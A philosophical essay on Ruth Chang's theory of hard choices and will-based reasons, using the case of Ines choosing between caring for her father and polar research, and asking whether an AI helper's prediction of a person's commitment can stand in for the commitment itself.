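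Kantians look for limits in the will itself. They argue that a rational agent must will in accordance with the moral law, but one can ask what reason the agent has to be rational in that sense. Chang instead derives the limits from given reasons. The Mafioso has most given reason not to shoot, and no commitment can change that. Chang also thinks that a fact must be able to count in favor of something before anyone can make it a reason for that thing. You can't normally will that wearing red shoes is a reason to donate a kidney, and Ines couldn't will that her father's house number is a reason to live near him.

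These limits block Cohen's conclusion, but Chang accepts consequences that many people will find hard to believe. She allows that the Mafioso may have more reason to shoot than he had before he committed, though never enough. She also compares Jane and Jill, who both have most reason to leave husbands who beat them. Jill has committed to her husband, so on Chang's account her reasons to leave outweigh her reasons to stay by less than Jane's do. It is more natural to say that Jill has exactly as much reason to leave as Jane but finds it harder.

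Chang's comparison between committing and inventing a word raises another difficulty. In her reply to the vagueness view, she argued that nobody can settle a hard case by decree, because one can still ask whether the decree was right. Now she compares commitment to a kind of decree. She can answer that Ines doesn't decree how the two lives compared before she committed. They were on a par, and still would be for anyone like her who hadn't committed. Ines only adds a reason of her own, so a colleague who commits to research isn't disagreeing with her. This answer is consistent, but Ines may still wonder whether she was right to put herself behind her father, whereas a teacher who has defined "glig" has no further question about what it means.

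*Hard Choices* mentions studies in which people's brain activity differed depending on whether they chose by external facts or by an internal state. These studies show at most that committing could be a distinct activity, because a brain scan can't show that committing has created a new reason.

The bootstrapping objection has a practical side too. Commitment can give Ines most reason to go home only if her given reasons have run out. If the research life was better all along and she failed to see it, her commitment won't have made the family life better, but she will probably believe that it has, and she won't be able to detect the mistake by introspection.

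### Committing for no decisive reason

Ines's given reasons have run out, so she has no decisive reason to commit to her father instead of the ice. Her commitment therefore looks arbitrary. Chang may only have replaced an arbitrary choice between lives with an arbitrary choice between reasons.

Chang replies that we can use reasons to assess an activity even when they don't guide it. Ines can have a good reason to commit rather than flip a coin, because it is good to have some control over what one has most reason to do. But no reason guides her toward closeness over discovery, just as no reason guides the teacher to make "glig" mean one thing rather than another. Chang thinks anyone who asks why Ines willed closeness rather than discovery has misunderstood what willing is.

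This reply prevents a regress in which Ines would need a reason for her commitment, then a reason for that reason, and so on, but it means accepting that nothing favors one commitment over the other. That is less damaging than it sounds, because Ines is choosing only between lives she has sufficient reason to live, and she can commit to either one for something good about it.

Still, nothing in the account seems to stop Ines from tossing a coin and then committing to whichever life it lands on. Most people would feel that the commitment ought to come from her. Chang has some sympathy with this, since she says that commitments seem to reflect who you already are as well as who you want to be. But if Ines's character guides her commitment, the commitment may not be up to her in the way Chang intends, and if her character doesn't guide it, a coin would do just as well. Chang's best answer may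 be that character can influence what Ines commits to without giving her a reason to commit to it.

People behave as if something guides the last step. *Incommensurability and Agency* gives the example of people looking for a house, who may find that a small place near work, a bigger one further away and one that needs repairs are unranked. They keep agonizing, and if they have to pick one arbitrarily, they may reconsider the choice afterward. Some may be struggling to commit, as Chang would say, but others still seem to be looking for a reason.

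### Whether she could unmake the reason at once

If Ines can create a reason by willing it, she can presumably destroy it by ceasing to will it. *Hard Choices* accepts that someone who commits to building a life with a partner can undo the commitment in the next moment. Such a reason doesn't seem able to hold Ines to anything. Suppose her father calls one evening when she is close to a result. If she can drop her commitment to him, ignore the phone and commit again at breakfast, she won't have gone against any will-based reason.

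Chang replies that given reasons are fragile too. Someone might pursue philosophy because she loves it, because it makes her life go well, and because she has committed to it. If she wakes up with long-term depression, she can lose all three reasons. People can also change their given reasons on purpose, though only indirectly. A philosopher who spends enough time with an environmental group may lose her passion for philosophy, and with it a reason to do philosophy. If a pill could remove the passion instantly, Chang says, we would not conclude that reasons based on passions had never been binding. She sees no reason why it should matter if a person can remove a reason by willing alone, without a pill.

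If Ines instead carried a pill that could end her love for her father whenever it became inconvenient, we might well say that her love no longer bound her to much. A reason may be binding partly because one can't get rid of it just when one would have to act on it.

A better reply uses a point about promises to oneself that Chang takes from Connie Rosati. Someone who has promised herself to quit smoking can break the promise, or she can decide to stop holding herself to it. Similarly, Ines can ignore her father's call while remaining committed to him, but she then acts against her will-based reason. To be free of that reason, she would have to give up her commitment to him altogether, and most people can't do that for one evening. But a tired person with an interesting result in front of her may not be honest about whether she is ignoring her commitment or giving it up.

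Other reasons can also remain after someone withdraws a commitment. Suppose Ines's father turned down a place in sheltered housing because he saw that she was staying. She owes him something because he relied on her, even if she never made a promise. Chang points out that a commitment to someone who can't rely on you, such as a fictional character or a distant celebrity, is very easy to give up, and she thinks this is as it should be. A commitment to research might be easier to leave than a commitment to a father, at least until Ines has students who rely on her.

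Pettit (2023), in *On Three Dogmas of Normativity*, doubts that people can withdraw at will. He agrees with Chang that options can be on a par and that comparisons need a covering consideration, but he rejects her claim that people can create reasons by willing. His account begins with people who need to rely on one another. If Ines merely reports that she seems to want to help her father, she can later excuse herself by saying she misread her own mind. If she says outright that helping him is the thing to do, she gives up that excuse, so others have more reason to believe her. Over time, such declarations and her private resolutions build a self that she and others rely on. She can't undo that self at will, even though she may have built it willingly.

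If Pettit is right, Ines needn't worry that her devotion could vanish on a February evening, but her will would no longer explain why she stayed devoted. Pettit also denies that putting oneself behind this self is a source of reasons in the way that values are. Chang could answer that Pettit is describing habits and a reputation, which Ines could keep even after she had stopped willing her father's needs to be reasons. That is possible, but it makes the will-based part harder to detect, since Ines would act and feel much the same without it. A more sympathetic comment by Peter Railton, which PhilArchive lists as *Commitment and Reasons*, proposes other ways to understand two of the assumptions that Chang attacks. Railton believes these could support a position very close to Chang's.

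### Living by a commitment and revising it

A commitment affects how Ines should respond to later offers. Suppose that in Broome's puzzle she had turned down the post with a technician by committing to her father, and her range had narrowed to weights from 0.52 to 0.6. The later offer, without the technician, would then be the worse option at every weight in that range, so she would have most reason to refuse it for as long as she stayed committed.

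She might still withdraw her commitment and go. In a 2021 abstract in her *Selected Publications*, Chang says that people in hard cases may rationally make a series of choices that leaves them with something worse than they could have had. Part of the point of such cases may even be that they let people change direction at a loss. This is more permissive than her 2005 view that someone who properly values options on a par won't let herself lose out by switching between them. The two views are consistent if the earlier one rules out only careless switching and not a real change of commitment, but Chang's abstract doesn't make that distinction.

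Ines has to revise her commitment if her given reasons change enough. Suppose her father dies. Her sister and her friend are still there, so the family life's score for closeness falls only from 8 to 5. The research life would now win by 5.4 to 4.04 at a weight of 0.52 and by 5 to 4.2 at 0.6. It would also win at every weight in her original range. She could keep willing closeness to matter more, but on Chang's view this could no longer give her most reason to stay.

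A commitment can also rest on a mistake. If Ines put herself behind her father's need for company and then learned that he much preferred her letters, she would have committed to a need he didn't have. She might stay devoted to him and write more often, or she might reconsider the whole choice. A better offer could also reopen the choice. With the technician, the research life wins at the very bottom of her narrowed range, so the two lives would be on a par again, and she could either reaffirm her commitment or give it up.

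On Chang's account, depression can make a commitment impossible to sustain, and the will-based reason then disappears. If this happened to Ines, she would lose the reason without having reconsidered her commitment. It would be sensible for her to wait until she recovers before giving up the flat, and then to find out whether she can still commit herself to her father's needs.

Sometimes Ines may no longer want to go on, even though nothing else has changed. Chang describes a couple who have grown apart after many years. If one partner's given reasons favor neither staying committed nor stopping, she may rationally do either, though staying will take an effort of will. Ines would have the same freedom, though she would owe her father fair warning and some help in finding other care. She would also have a given reason not to use that freedom often. If she committed to a different life every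 few months, she might have most reason to live each one while it lasted, but she would never become someone her father could count on or stay on the ice long enough to finish a study.

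## Whether a predicted commitment can replace an actual one

Suppose Ines hasn't committed to either life, but a helper can predict without error what she would do if she tried to settle the question. It predicts that she would commit to her father. The helper could then treat her as already committed and start arranging her life around him. That would spare her months of agonizing, and she would apparently get what she was going to choose anyway.

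### Why Chang thinks a forecast is not enough

Chang discussed such forecasts in a talk at Oxford in February 2025. According to Cheng, in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, she granted that machines can predict how people would commit in hard choices. But she argued that a machine's values and a person's come apart if the person never actually commits. Applied to Ines, the reasoning runs as follows:

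1. Her two lives are on a par, so her given reasons don't make either one better.
2. Committing to her father would give her a further reason to live near him, and the source of that reason would be her own act of willing.
3. She hasn't performed that act.
4. So she doesn't have the reason yet, and a helper that counts it is wrong about what she values.

A better forecast doesn't affect any of these steps. Even if you know for certain that a teacher will start calling clear and insightful papers "glig" next term, the word means nothing to her today. Fred's case is different because the diamond is already in box B, and a helper that works out what Fred would choose if he knew more is relying on that fact.

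Chang (2021), in *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, complains that AI designers presume the values in a choice are "out there" to be found. She imagines that you would give up fancy meals to use your artistic talents, while she would put up with drudgery to have a big house and garden. Each of you settles, by choosing, how much security counts against satisfying work. She adds that nobody can learn the details of people's commitments by watching what they do, since commitments are internal.

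As Wang noted about Lisbon and Barcelona, a single choice doesn't show whether someone preferred what they chose. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, makes a similar point about repeated choices. Suppose tennis and soccer are on a par for you. If you commit to tennis, you will choose it again, as you would if you had always preferred it. If you drift into tennis, you may play soccer next time, as you would if you were indifferent. A helper that had only watched Ines might correctly predict that she will rent the flat in her father's street without knowing whether she will have committed to him. This is a practical problem for real helpers, but not for one that can predict the commitment itself. Against such a helper, Chang has to rely on the argument that the act of committing must actually take place.

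It also matters whether Ines *will* commit or only *would*. If she is going to commit in September whatever the helper does, a helper that treats her as committed in June is three months early. But if she would commit only if she had to face the choice, and the helper arranges things so that she never faces it, the helper has prevented the commitment that would have made its ranking correct.

### A later choice that is still hard for her

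In the example with two scores for each life, every weight on closeness from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible for Ines. Committing to her father would narrow the range to between 0.52 and 0.6. The helper narrows the range before she commits, because it predicts that she will.

A few weeks later, someone has to plan her winter. She could spend it in her home town, analyzing old data and seeing her father most days, which scores 6 for closeness and 3 for discovery. Or she could spend it at a field station with a good telephone line, which scores 4 for closeness and 5 for discovery.

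| Weight on closeness | Winter at home (6, 3) | Winter at the station (4, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.52 | 4.56 | 4.48 |
| 0.6 | 4.8 | 4.4 |

For Ines the two winters are on a par, because the station ranks higher at a weight of 0.4 and home ranks higher at 0.6. The helper considers only weights from 0.52 upward, where home always ranks higher, and reports that a winter at home is better for her. If Ines considered the same two options herself, she would find the choice hard.

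The same mistake would recur. Suppose Ines faces many hard choices between an option with more closeness and one with more discovery, and the weights at which the two options tie are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. The helper would find a winner whenever the tie falls below 0.52, which is 60% of the time, and it would always be the option with more closeness. After a few years, Ines would be living near her father without having put herself behind that life. She wouldn't even have drifted into it in Chang's sense, because a person who drifts still chooses.

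One could reply that this does Ines no harm, since a winter at home is no worse for her than a winter at the station. In *Ruth Chang*, an article in Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, an interviewer made a similar point to Chang, suggesting that such a machine would go wrong only in the hard cases. She compared the machine to well-meaning parents who decide that their child should become a doctor and marry a particular person. The child may have a good life, but it will be the life of the person the parents wanted them to be.

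The comparison doesn't quite fit a helper with a perfect forecast. Parents like these impose their own picture of the child, whereas the helper goes by what Ines herself would do, so she loses less. She still gets a life that she had sufficient reason to live and would have chosen. But she can't truthfully say that she had most reason to live it, and on Chang's account she could have made that true by committing to it.

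How much this matters depends on the choice. Chang says in *Human in the Loop!* that flipping a coin in a hard choice is never "intrinsically" permissible, meaning that how the options compare never permits it, though other reasons, such as saving time, might. Wang disagrees about minor choices and sees nothing wrong with picking arbitrarily between Lisbon and Barcelona. On either view, if Ines is busy, she could let the helper use its forecast to plan one winter. But it would be a mistake to record the result as a fact about what is better for her and carry it over to the next choice, and eventually to the choice of a whole life.

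### Whether a firm disposition is already part of who she is

If the helper can be certain that Ines would commit to her father, something about her now must make that true. Perhaps she is already devoted to him, in the same way that we call people brave before they have met any danger. Committing would then only make her devotion official.

Chang argues that a commitment is not a disposition, because nobody can acquire a disposition or a desire just by deciding to. She also considers whether committing means endorsing the desires you would have if you were less resentful, lazy or selfish. This is close to Yudkowsky's third upgrade, in which people become more the people they wish they were. Chang replies that commitments seem to reflect who a person already is, not only who they want to be.

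That reply also helps her opponent, because if commitments reflect who Ines already is, a good enough helper might see that part of her directly. This is surely right if Ines has committed without noticing. If she has been willing her father's needs to be reasons since his hands began to shake, the helper is detecting a commitment rather than predicting one. It should then narrow the range of weights, because otherwise it would misstate her values.

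The case is harder if Ines is only disposed to commit and hasn't yet done so. In the example, her lives are on a par *after* the helper has considered everything about her as she is, so her warmth toward her father and her dislike of being alone have already helped to fix the scores and the range of weights. Counting these traits again because they would lead her to commit repeats a mistake Chang found in the view that a want can break a deadlock between a pear and a banana. If the helper left the disposition out the first time, the helper should include it and check whether the lives are still on a par. If they aren't, Ines never had a hard choice and doesn't need a commitment, predicted or actual.

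So the objection works against a careless version of Chang's argument, in which nothing about Ines favors her father until she consciously decides. But it doesn't show that being about to commit is the same as having committed. The two would be hard to tell apart in practice, because someone who has committed without noticing may feel and behave like someone who is about to commit.

### Whether a simulation could commit for her

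A helper might predict what Ines would commit to by simulating her in enough detail that the simulation thinks as she does, and running it until it commits. Whether a simulation can have a will is a separate dispute, but suppose this one does. The simulation may then have actually made a commitment.

Chang's answer doesn't depend on that dispute. She holds that will-based reasons are private, so willing something to be a reason can make it one only for the person who wills it. If other people's willing counted too, you could will that Harry's need for a kidney is not a reason for me to give him mine, while I will that it is. If both acts succeeded, I would both have the reason and not have it. A simulated Ines who commits to her father therefore gives herself a reason to visit him, but she doesn't give the actual Ines one.

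Someone could object that the simulation isn't another person. If it were Ines herself, continuing her life in a different form, then its commitment would be hers. But the helper's simulation runs while the original Ines is sitting at her desk, still undecided. Chang's own example of exact duplicates, one of whom commits while the other doesn't, treats them as two people with different reasons. The simulation may have begun as a perfect copy, but once it commits, it differs from Ines in exactly the respect that matters. (If the simulation really does have a will, the helper has also brought into existence a woman devoted to a father she can't visit.)

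Ines might still use the simulation's result. The helper could show her which feature of the family life the simulation committed to, and she could commit to the same one. Villiger thinks people can do something like this with text from a language model. Someone torn between medicine and philosophy might find in it the idea of becoming a person who pursues truth whether or not it is useful, and adopt that as a reason of their own. But Villiger thinks it would be inappropriate to ask ChatGPT which career to choose and simply commit to its answer, because that commitment would rest on no reasons. The person has to recognize something in the text as a reason. A simulated commitment can likewise serve as a proposal, which becomes Ines's own commitment only if she takes it up.

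### Telling her what she would do

Once the helper shows Ines its forecast, the forecast may no longer hold, because it predicted what she would do without hearing it. In an easy choice this would make little difference, because her reasons would still decide the matter. In a hard choice her given reasons don't settle it, so even a slight push could change what she does.

Suppose Ines is suggestible and commits to whichever option the helper says she would choose, her father or research. The helper's predictions would always come true, but the helper would be deciding for her. Now suppose she resents being predicted and does the opposite of whatever she hears. No prediction announced to her could come true, although one kept from her might still be correct. Yudkowsky's word "muddle" fits this second case, because her volition would reverse as soon as anyone reported it to her.

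*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers a more general doubt: if an agent is free to choose, nobody can always predict what she will do, even with full information about her and her situation, and even if she doesn't decide by a random process. The contrary Ines is a simple example for forecasts that she hears. If the claim also holds for sealed forecasts, the errorless helper is impossible, and Chang's argument concerns a case that could never arise. The argument would still matter, because the same question of whether a forecast can stand in for the act would arise for a helper with a 90% chance of being right, which would also sometimes be wrong about the act.

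### Levi on deliberating and predicting at once

Some philosophers think Ines can't believe the forecast while she is still making up her mind. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that a person can't predict what she will do while deliberating about it as something under her control. His weak thesis is that someone who is choosing must regard each of her options as a serious possibility. His strong thesis is that she shouldn't assign a probability to her taking any of them.

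His argument uses a bet. Suppose Ines is choosing between two offices and strictly prefers the sunny one. Someone offers her a bet that pays $100 if she picks it. Since she can take the bet and then pick the sunny office, she loses nothing by paying up to $100 for it. If the fair price of a bet measures how probable she thinks the outcome is, she must be certain she will pick the sunny office. By the weak thesis, the dark office is then no longer an option for her, and she has nothing left to choose. The same would happen in every choice, so principles of rational choice would never rule out anything a person could really do. Levi avoids this result by denying that she should have such probabilities while she deliberates.

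This argument has less force in hard choices. Levi admits that if someone likes two options equally, her preferences don't fix what she should pay for a bet on either one, only that she should be certain of taking one of the two. The same seems true of options on a par. Ines might bet that she will go home, with $100 at stake, and still leave for the ice, because a small improvement to one option needn't decide between them. The bet therefore doesn't push her toward certainty about what she will do. Levi also supports his strong thesis by arguing that probabilities for one's own options are no use in deliberation, and that reason would still apply to her.

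Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, uses the lighter example of choosing between red and white wine with dinner tonight. You may already have some idea how likely you are to choose red. Levi and those who agree with him say you can't rationally keep that probability once you start deliberating. Hájek disagrees, rebuts their main arguments, and suggests several uses for such probabilities.

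Even if Levi is right, the helper can still predict what Ines will do, because Levi allows predictions by anyone who isn't deliberating. Ines can predict it too, before she starts to deliberate. But his thesis would make it risky to tell her the prediction. If she fully believed that she was going to commit to her father, then by the weak thesis she would no longer regard the research life as open. She would stop deliberating without having committed, so a correct prediction would have interfered with the commitment.

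Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, gives a better account of what it would be like for Ines to believe the forecast. She distinguishes predicting whether you will do something, which depends on evidence about what you are like, from deciding whether to do it, which depends on the considerations for and against doing it. In her example, neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will make you go for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, but believing them won't make you walk. For you to walk intentionally, they have to make you decide to walk, and you will decide because of something like the fresh air, not because of the evidence that you are going to.

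So far this supports Chang, since knowing that you will decide never amounts to deciding. But Hieronymi also thinks, against Levi, that you can know what you will decide and still decide it. She points out that an outcome can be certain and still depend on you. You might have a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming fatal whatever you do. That outcome is uncertain but doesn't depend on you, so you can only plan around it. It would be a mistake to treat your own decision that way, however certain you are of it, because it won't happen unless you make it. Hieronymi describes a woman whose best friend is sure that she will adopt a child. The woman trusts her friend and admits, "Yes, I know I will." But she doesn't yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to, and she still has to reach the decision herself.

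Hieronymi's examples concern things that people have strong reason to do, so the woman in the example will come to share her friend's view as she appreciates the case for adopting. Ines already appreciates the case for both lives, and there is no decisive reason left for her to find. A forecast that she will commit gives her nothing further to understand, and it may tempt her to wait for the commitment to happen, as if her own act were outside her control.

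### Finding an answer by making the decision

Yudkowsky came close to Chang's point in 2004, when he expected people to answer moral questions "by making the decision". He added that we "cannot ask our volitions for an answer" if that is the only way we know to get one.

Taken alone, the remark suggests that no extrapolation could settle Ines's choice. But elsewhere in the essay he says that he intends the extrapolation to cover the process by which people gradually work through such questions, so a model of Ines making her decision would be part of her extrapolated volition. He also says that the machine should leave the options open if humanity's course depends on decisions that people haven't made *and that nobody can predict*.

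Yudkowsky and Chang give different reasons for waiting until a person actually commits, and only Chang's still applies when the forecast is perfect. Yudkowsky's reason is spread, the unpredictability of a person's extrapolated volition, and a volition that can be predicted without error has none. Chang's reason is that the person hasn't yet made the commitment. Someone who thinks extrapolation only reveals what a person wants should side with Yudkowsky here. If committing adds something to what the person has reason to want, Chang's reason is the better one.

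Yudkowsky's proposal can accommodate Chang's conclusion. When asked which of her desires the extrapolation should include, Ines could answer that the helper shouldn't count her commitments until she has made them. Many people would probably say the same about marriage. The helper would then have to ignore its forecast because Ines wants it to, even if the forecast is correct.

### Wang's Resolution Problem

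The argument so far relies on Chang's view that willing creates reasons, which Raz and Pettit reject. Wang reaches a similar conclusion without that view. For Wang, a person resolves a hard choice by forming a preference where they had none, through deliberation and without learning anything new. Flipping a coin or applying a fixed set of weights doesn't count, because the person has to change. If Sartre's student had decided through deliberation to join the Free French, he would have changed himself in the process.

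Wang argues that AI agents can't do this, and calls their inability the Resolution Problem. It would remain even if they could recognize hard choices. People can reconsider their ends and reorder their priorities, but Wang knows of no technology that lets a machine change its objectives as people do. Some programs can revise their own reward models to a limited extent, but people design the higher-level rules for those revisions, and do so for their own purposes.

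The contrast is less sharp than Wang makes it. Ines's father may have brought her up to be dutiful, and his lessons may now govern how she revises her priorities. Wang would reply that human self-revision usually doesn't serve a designer's purposes or answer to their authority. But that is a difference of degree, and engineers could reduce it.

Wang isn't sure that machines should resolve hard choices themselves. A machine that can change its objectives may come to pursue ones that people don't share, and it will be harder to interpret. People may also want to reserve some trade-offs for themselves. But handing the choice back to a person isn't always practical, and picking at random breaks the connection between what the agent is like and what it does. Wang thinks machines would have to be able to resolve hard choices if anyone ever wants to hold them accountable for those choices.

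Solving the Resolution Problem would do little to help Ines. A machine that resolved a hard choice would be changing itself, so it might come to strongly prefer family life while she still had no such preference. Predicting her commitment avoids this difficulty, since the helper relies on the outcome of her deliberation instead of its own. But on Wang's definition the choice stays hard until she has changed, and predicting that she would change doesn't bring that change about. Raz can object similarly. He thinks people acquire new ways to succeed and fail when they adopt a goal, and Ines hasn't adopted one merely because the helper knows that she would. The case against replacing a commitment with a prediction is therefore stronger than the case for will-based reasons, because anyone who thinks that choosing changes what a person has reason to do can accept it.

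### Patients who can no longer choose

When a patient is unconscious or too ill to decide, doctors commonly ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. This practice looks mistaken if a prediction can never replace a person's own choice.

The forecasts are often wrong. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 studies in which patients and their surrogates separately answered questions about treatment in imagined illnesses. The surrogates correctly predicted the patients' answers 68% of the time. They did no better when the patients had chosen them as surrogates or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. A year later the same researchers found that a simple rule did about as well as the surrogates. The rule was to treat if there was at least a 1% chance that the patient would afterward be able to reason, remember and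 communicate. Annette Rid and David Wendler have since proposed a "patient preference predictor" based on surveys of similar people, and in 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed training a language model on what the patient had written.

These figures measure agreement with the answer a patient gave, which isn't always the same as knowing what the patient valued. Suppose patients are torn in 30% of cases, and in those cases are equally likely to give either answer. A surrogate who understood their values perfectly would match their answers in the other 70% of cases and in half of the torn ones, or 85% in total. A machine that did better would be predicting which answer torn patients give. It could do that very well without providing any more information about which treatment was better for them.

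Chang's argument is an obstacle only for patients whose options are on a par and who never committed to one. Most patients aren't in that position. Someone who refused blood transfusions all her life made that commitment long ago, and her family is reporting it. A patient who had strong reasons to want a treatment doesn't need to have committed to it.

Suppose Ines falls into a crevasse before she has committed to either life and can't make decisions for some months. One hospital is near her father, and another is far away but has a better program for recovering the kind of concentration her work requires. Her given reasons favor neither, and the helper knows she would have chosen to be near her father. It seems right to take her there, because she has made no commitment to follow, someone has to choose, and doing what she would have done is more respectful than flipping a coin or following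 a doctor's taste.

Predicting Ines's commitment is still not equivalent to her making it. The helper may use the prediction because both hospitals are acceptable and Ines can't choose for herself, and the second condition doesn't hold while she is healthy. The prediction also doesn't make the nearer hospital better for her. If she recovers in the spring, the helper should return to the full range of weights, from 0.4 to 0.6, because she will have spent a winter near her father without committing to him, and she may still commit to the ice.

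## Acting for a person who has not yet decided

Ines has not made up her mind, but the landlord in her father's street and the university both want an answer. A helper acting for her has to deal with them before it knows which life she will commit to. If it does nothing, she may lose the flat and the post.

Yudkowsky lists several things a helper could do for Fred, who has asked for box A when the diamond is in box B. The helper could advise him to ask for B, open both boxes so he can look, hand him B, quietly move the diamond into A, destroy A with a flamethrower, or let him make his own mistake so that he learns to choose more carefully. Most of these make sense only because one box holds a diamond. If Ines's two lives are on a par, the helper has no better life to give her, and destroying one of the options would be the worst thing it could do. It can still keep both lives available, ask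 her, toss a coin, follow a default or decide for her.

### Keeping both lives available

Yudkowsky's 2004 rule for a superintelligence is to "leave options open, waiting for our decision" when nobody can yet predict which course humankind will take. If people's volitions are too chaotic to extrapolate, he says a young Friendly AI (his term for an AI built to be safe and benevolent) should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

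He states the rule for humankind, so applying it to one person is an inference. The reasoning carries over fairly well, since Ines's future also depends on a decision she hasn't made. But humanity might be able to wait for centuries, while Ines has less time to decide because her father's hands shake.

An August 2008 comment by Yudkowsky comes closer to Ines's case. He denied ever having said that extrapolating human morality gives a single outcome. He wrote that a Friendly AI run on "an extrapolated human" should act only on the coherent parts, and that where there are "multiple attractors", it should "hold satisficing avenues open, not try to decide itself". An attractor is a state that a process tends to settle into, as some versions of Ines settle on family and others on research. "Satisficing" means good enough, so the helper doesn't have to preserve every possible research life, or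 even this particular post, as long as Ines could still have a good research life.

Yudkowsky sets a stricter limit for people who help their friends. He says they shouldn't extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of meddling. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that answer. Yudkowsky makes exceptions for cases such as parents and children, and he thinks a superintelligence needs different precautions. But the worry about bad extrapolation applies to any helper that hasn't shown it can predict well.

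A helper can still do a lot while keeping a person's options open. Yudkowsky suggests that when someone's pizza preferences are circular, one could let them pick their own toppings and focus on making sure the pizza isn't poisonous. Abandoning them or giving them your own favorite topping would be less helpful. For Ines, the helper can get her father's tremor diagnosed, keep her passport valid and find out whether the university would hold the post, since she would want these things done whichever life she chose.

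### What waiting costs

Suppose that each month there is a 3% chance that Ines's father declines too far for the family life she has in mind, and a 5% chance that the university gives the post to someone else. If the two risks are independent, there is a 37% chance that both lives will still be available after a year. There is a 32% chance that she will have lost only the research life, a 17% chance that she will have lost only the family life, and a 14% chance that she will have lost both.

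In this example, waiting therefore favors the family life. It is almost twice as likely to remove only the research life as only the family life, although nobody has decided against research. The helper can correct some of this by trying to keep open whichever option is disappearing faster. If the university agrees to hold the post for a year, most of the imbalance goes away.

Trying to live both lives in the meantime can also turn out worse than choosing either one. Suppose Ines flies home every third week and fits short trips to the ice in between. Her father gets used to saying goodbye, and her data have gaps. In the example with two scores for each life, this arrangement might score 4.8 for closeness and 4.8 for discovery, which makes 4.8 overall whatever weight she gives to closeness. The family life and the research life each score at least 5 at every permissible weight, so both are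 better than the arrangement meant to keep them open.

Not every mixture is this bad. One that scored more than 6 on both would be better than either life at every permissible weight, and Ines would no longer have a hard choice. One that scored between 5 and 6 on both would be on a par with each of them. So the helper has to assess the mixture as a third option with its own drawbacks, and can't assume that it is a safe option while Ines decides.

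Yudkowsky's proposal for humanity requires less agreement among people to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer toward one. By analogy, it suggests that when the helper has to act, it should be readier to prevent things than to bring them about. If Ines wrote a resignation letter at 2 a.m., the helper would need only modest confidence to hold it until morning, but much more to accept a job in her name.

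If waiting has to end, somebody has to set a default. A helper might choose whichever option is easier to reverse. That works for the flat, which Ines can leave with a month's notice, but she can't get back her father's last good years or a post that comes up once. It would be better for Ines to set the default herself, for instance by telling the helper to turn down the post if she has said nothing by the first of March. The helper should remind her in February, because if she forgets the date, she won't have chosen at all. If she knowingly lets it pass, she may at least be drifting in Chang's sense.

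### Machines designed to ask

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang distinguishes machines that aid a decision from machines that make it. A career app that aids the decision might tell you what percentage of people with your psychological profile have succeeded as lawyers and as graphic designers, and leave the choice to you. Some technologists want to prohibit machines that make decisions. Chang doubts that any government could enforce this ban worldwide, and points out that algorithms already decide which news people read and who gets a mortgage. She would rather make decision-making machines safer by choosing carefully where people step in.

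People can already influence a machine's decisions in several ways. A person may have to launch an autonomous weapon, or may be able to abort its decision. A machine that is uncertain about its objective can learn it by watching people or interacting with them. A programmer can also set the weights for different factors. Chang proposes that people also step in when the machine recognizes that the options are on a par. She told Cherwell that this design change is expensive but necessary for alignment. In her view, forcing a ranking on such options distorts people's values, and a machine that acts on the distortion at scale is misaligned.

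*The Parity Model*, an announcement by Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes Chang's attempt to build this. She leads the one-year project with the roboticist Nick Hawes, on a grant from a British public program for AI safety. The project uses simplified "toy" models, including one part on recruitment. When two candidates are on a par, the system flags the choice, and the hiring committee works out which values matter most. The committee's answer shapes both the decision and the algorithm's later behavior.

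The other part is an app for personal hard choices, based on a large language model. Someone like Ines would enter her options. The app would determine whether the choice is hard, take her through the values at stake, and draw out commitments that might resolve it. The announcement describes a prototype in development and gives no results, so it doesn't show whether the app can distinguish a hard choice from an uninformed one, or whether people are glad to have used it.

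The plan to let people's answers shape the algorithm needs care, because an answer may not express a commitment. Suppose Ines tells the app that she will spend this winter at home, because she is tired and home is easier. If the app records that as a commitment to closeness, it will narrow her range of permissible weights without good reason, as a helper would by relying on a forecast. It could avoid this by asking whether she is deciding what matters to her or only where to spend the winter. The app would also need to check even real commitments from time to time, since Chang thinks people can withdraw them.

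### Asking without steering

Asking Ines what she wants can change her answer. Levitt's coin toss swayed some people, and a conversation can do more because it can include arguments and draw on knowledge of the person. The experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues with simulated future selves suggests that much of the steering comes from hearing only one side, though it measured which way people leaned, not what they later did.

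The helper should present both lives in the same form. If it shows Ines a film of her father trying to pour tea, it shouldn't describe the research life with a chart of publications. It should ask what she thinks before giving her any material, so that she can later see whether her view has changed, and it should keep its forecast to itself unless she asks. It should also accept "neither yet" as an answer, since Nielsen and Rigotti's results give little reason to trust a forced one.

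A helper can also test for its own influence. Suppose it serves 2,000 people who are as torn as Ines, and mentions the family life first to a randomly chosen half of them. If 56% of that half choose family, compared with 44% of the others, the order has moved the result by 12 points, about as much as Levitt's coin did. With Ines alone, it could ask on eight different days and name each life last on four of them. If she picks the last-named life at least seven times, the order is probably influencing her, because someone answering at random would do that only about 3.5% of the time. (She will remember some of her earlier answers, so this is only a rough check.)

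Equal treatment is fair only if the choice is in fact hard. If the research life were clearly worse for Ines, a helper that gave both lives the same time and the same quality of film would mislead her. The helper should look for errors first and then balance its presentation.

### Tossing a coin

If Ines is tired of questions, the helper could toss a coin. Chang objects to this in hard choices, where the options are on a par, but she allows it in three situations that look similar. One is uncertainty, where you are in effect choosing between two black boxes. The others are when the options are incomparable and when the relevant concept is vague.

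A helper would find this hard to apply because it would have to know that the lives Ines is choosing between are on a par and not incomparable, and nobody has a reliable test for that. The prohibition is also broad, since *Hard Choices* counts decisions about hairstyles, desserts and toaster ovens as potentially hard. Chang can still allow a coin flip for the toaster oven if it saves time. Wang doesn't require that justification when the stakes are as low as in his choice between Lisbon and Barcelona.

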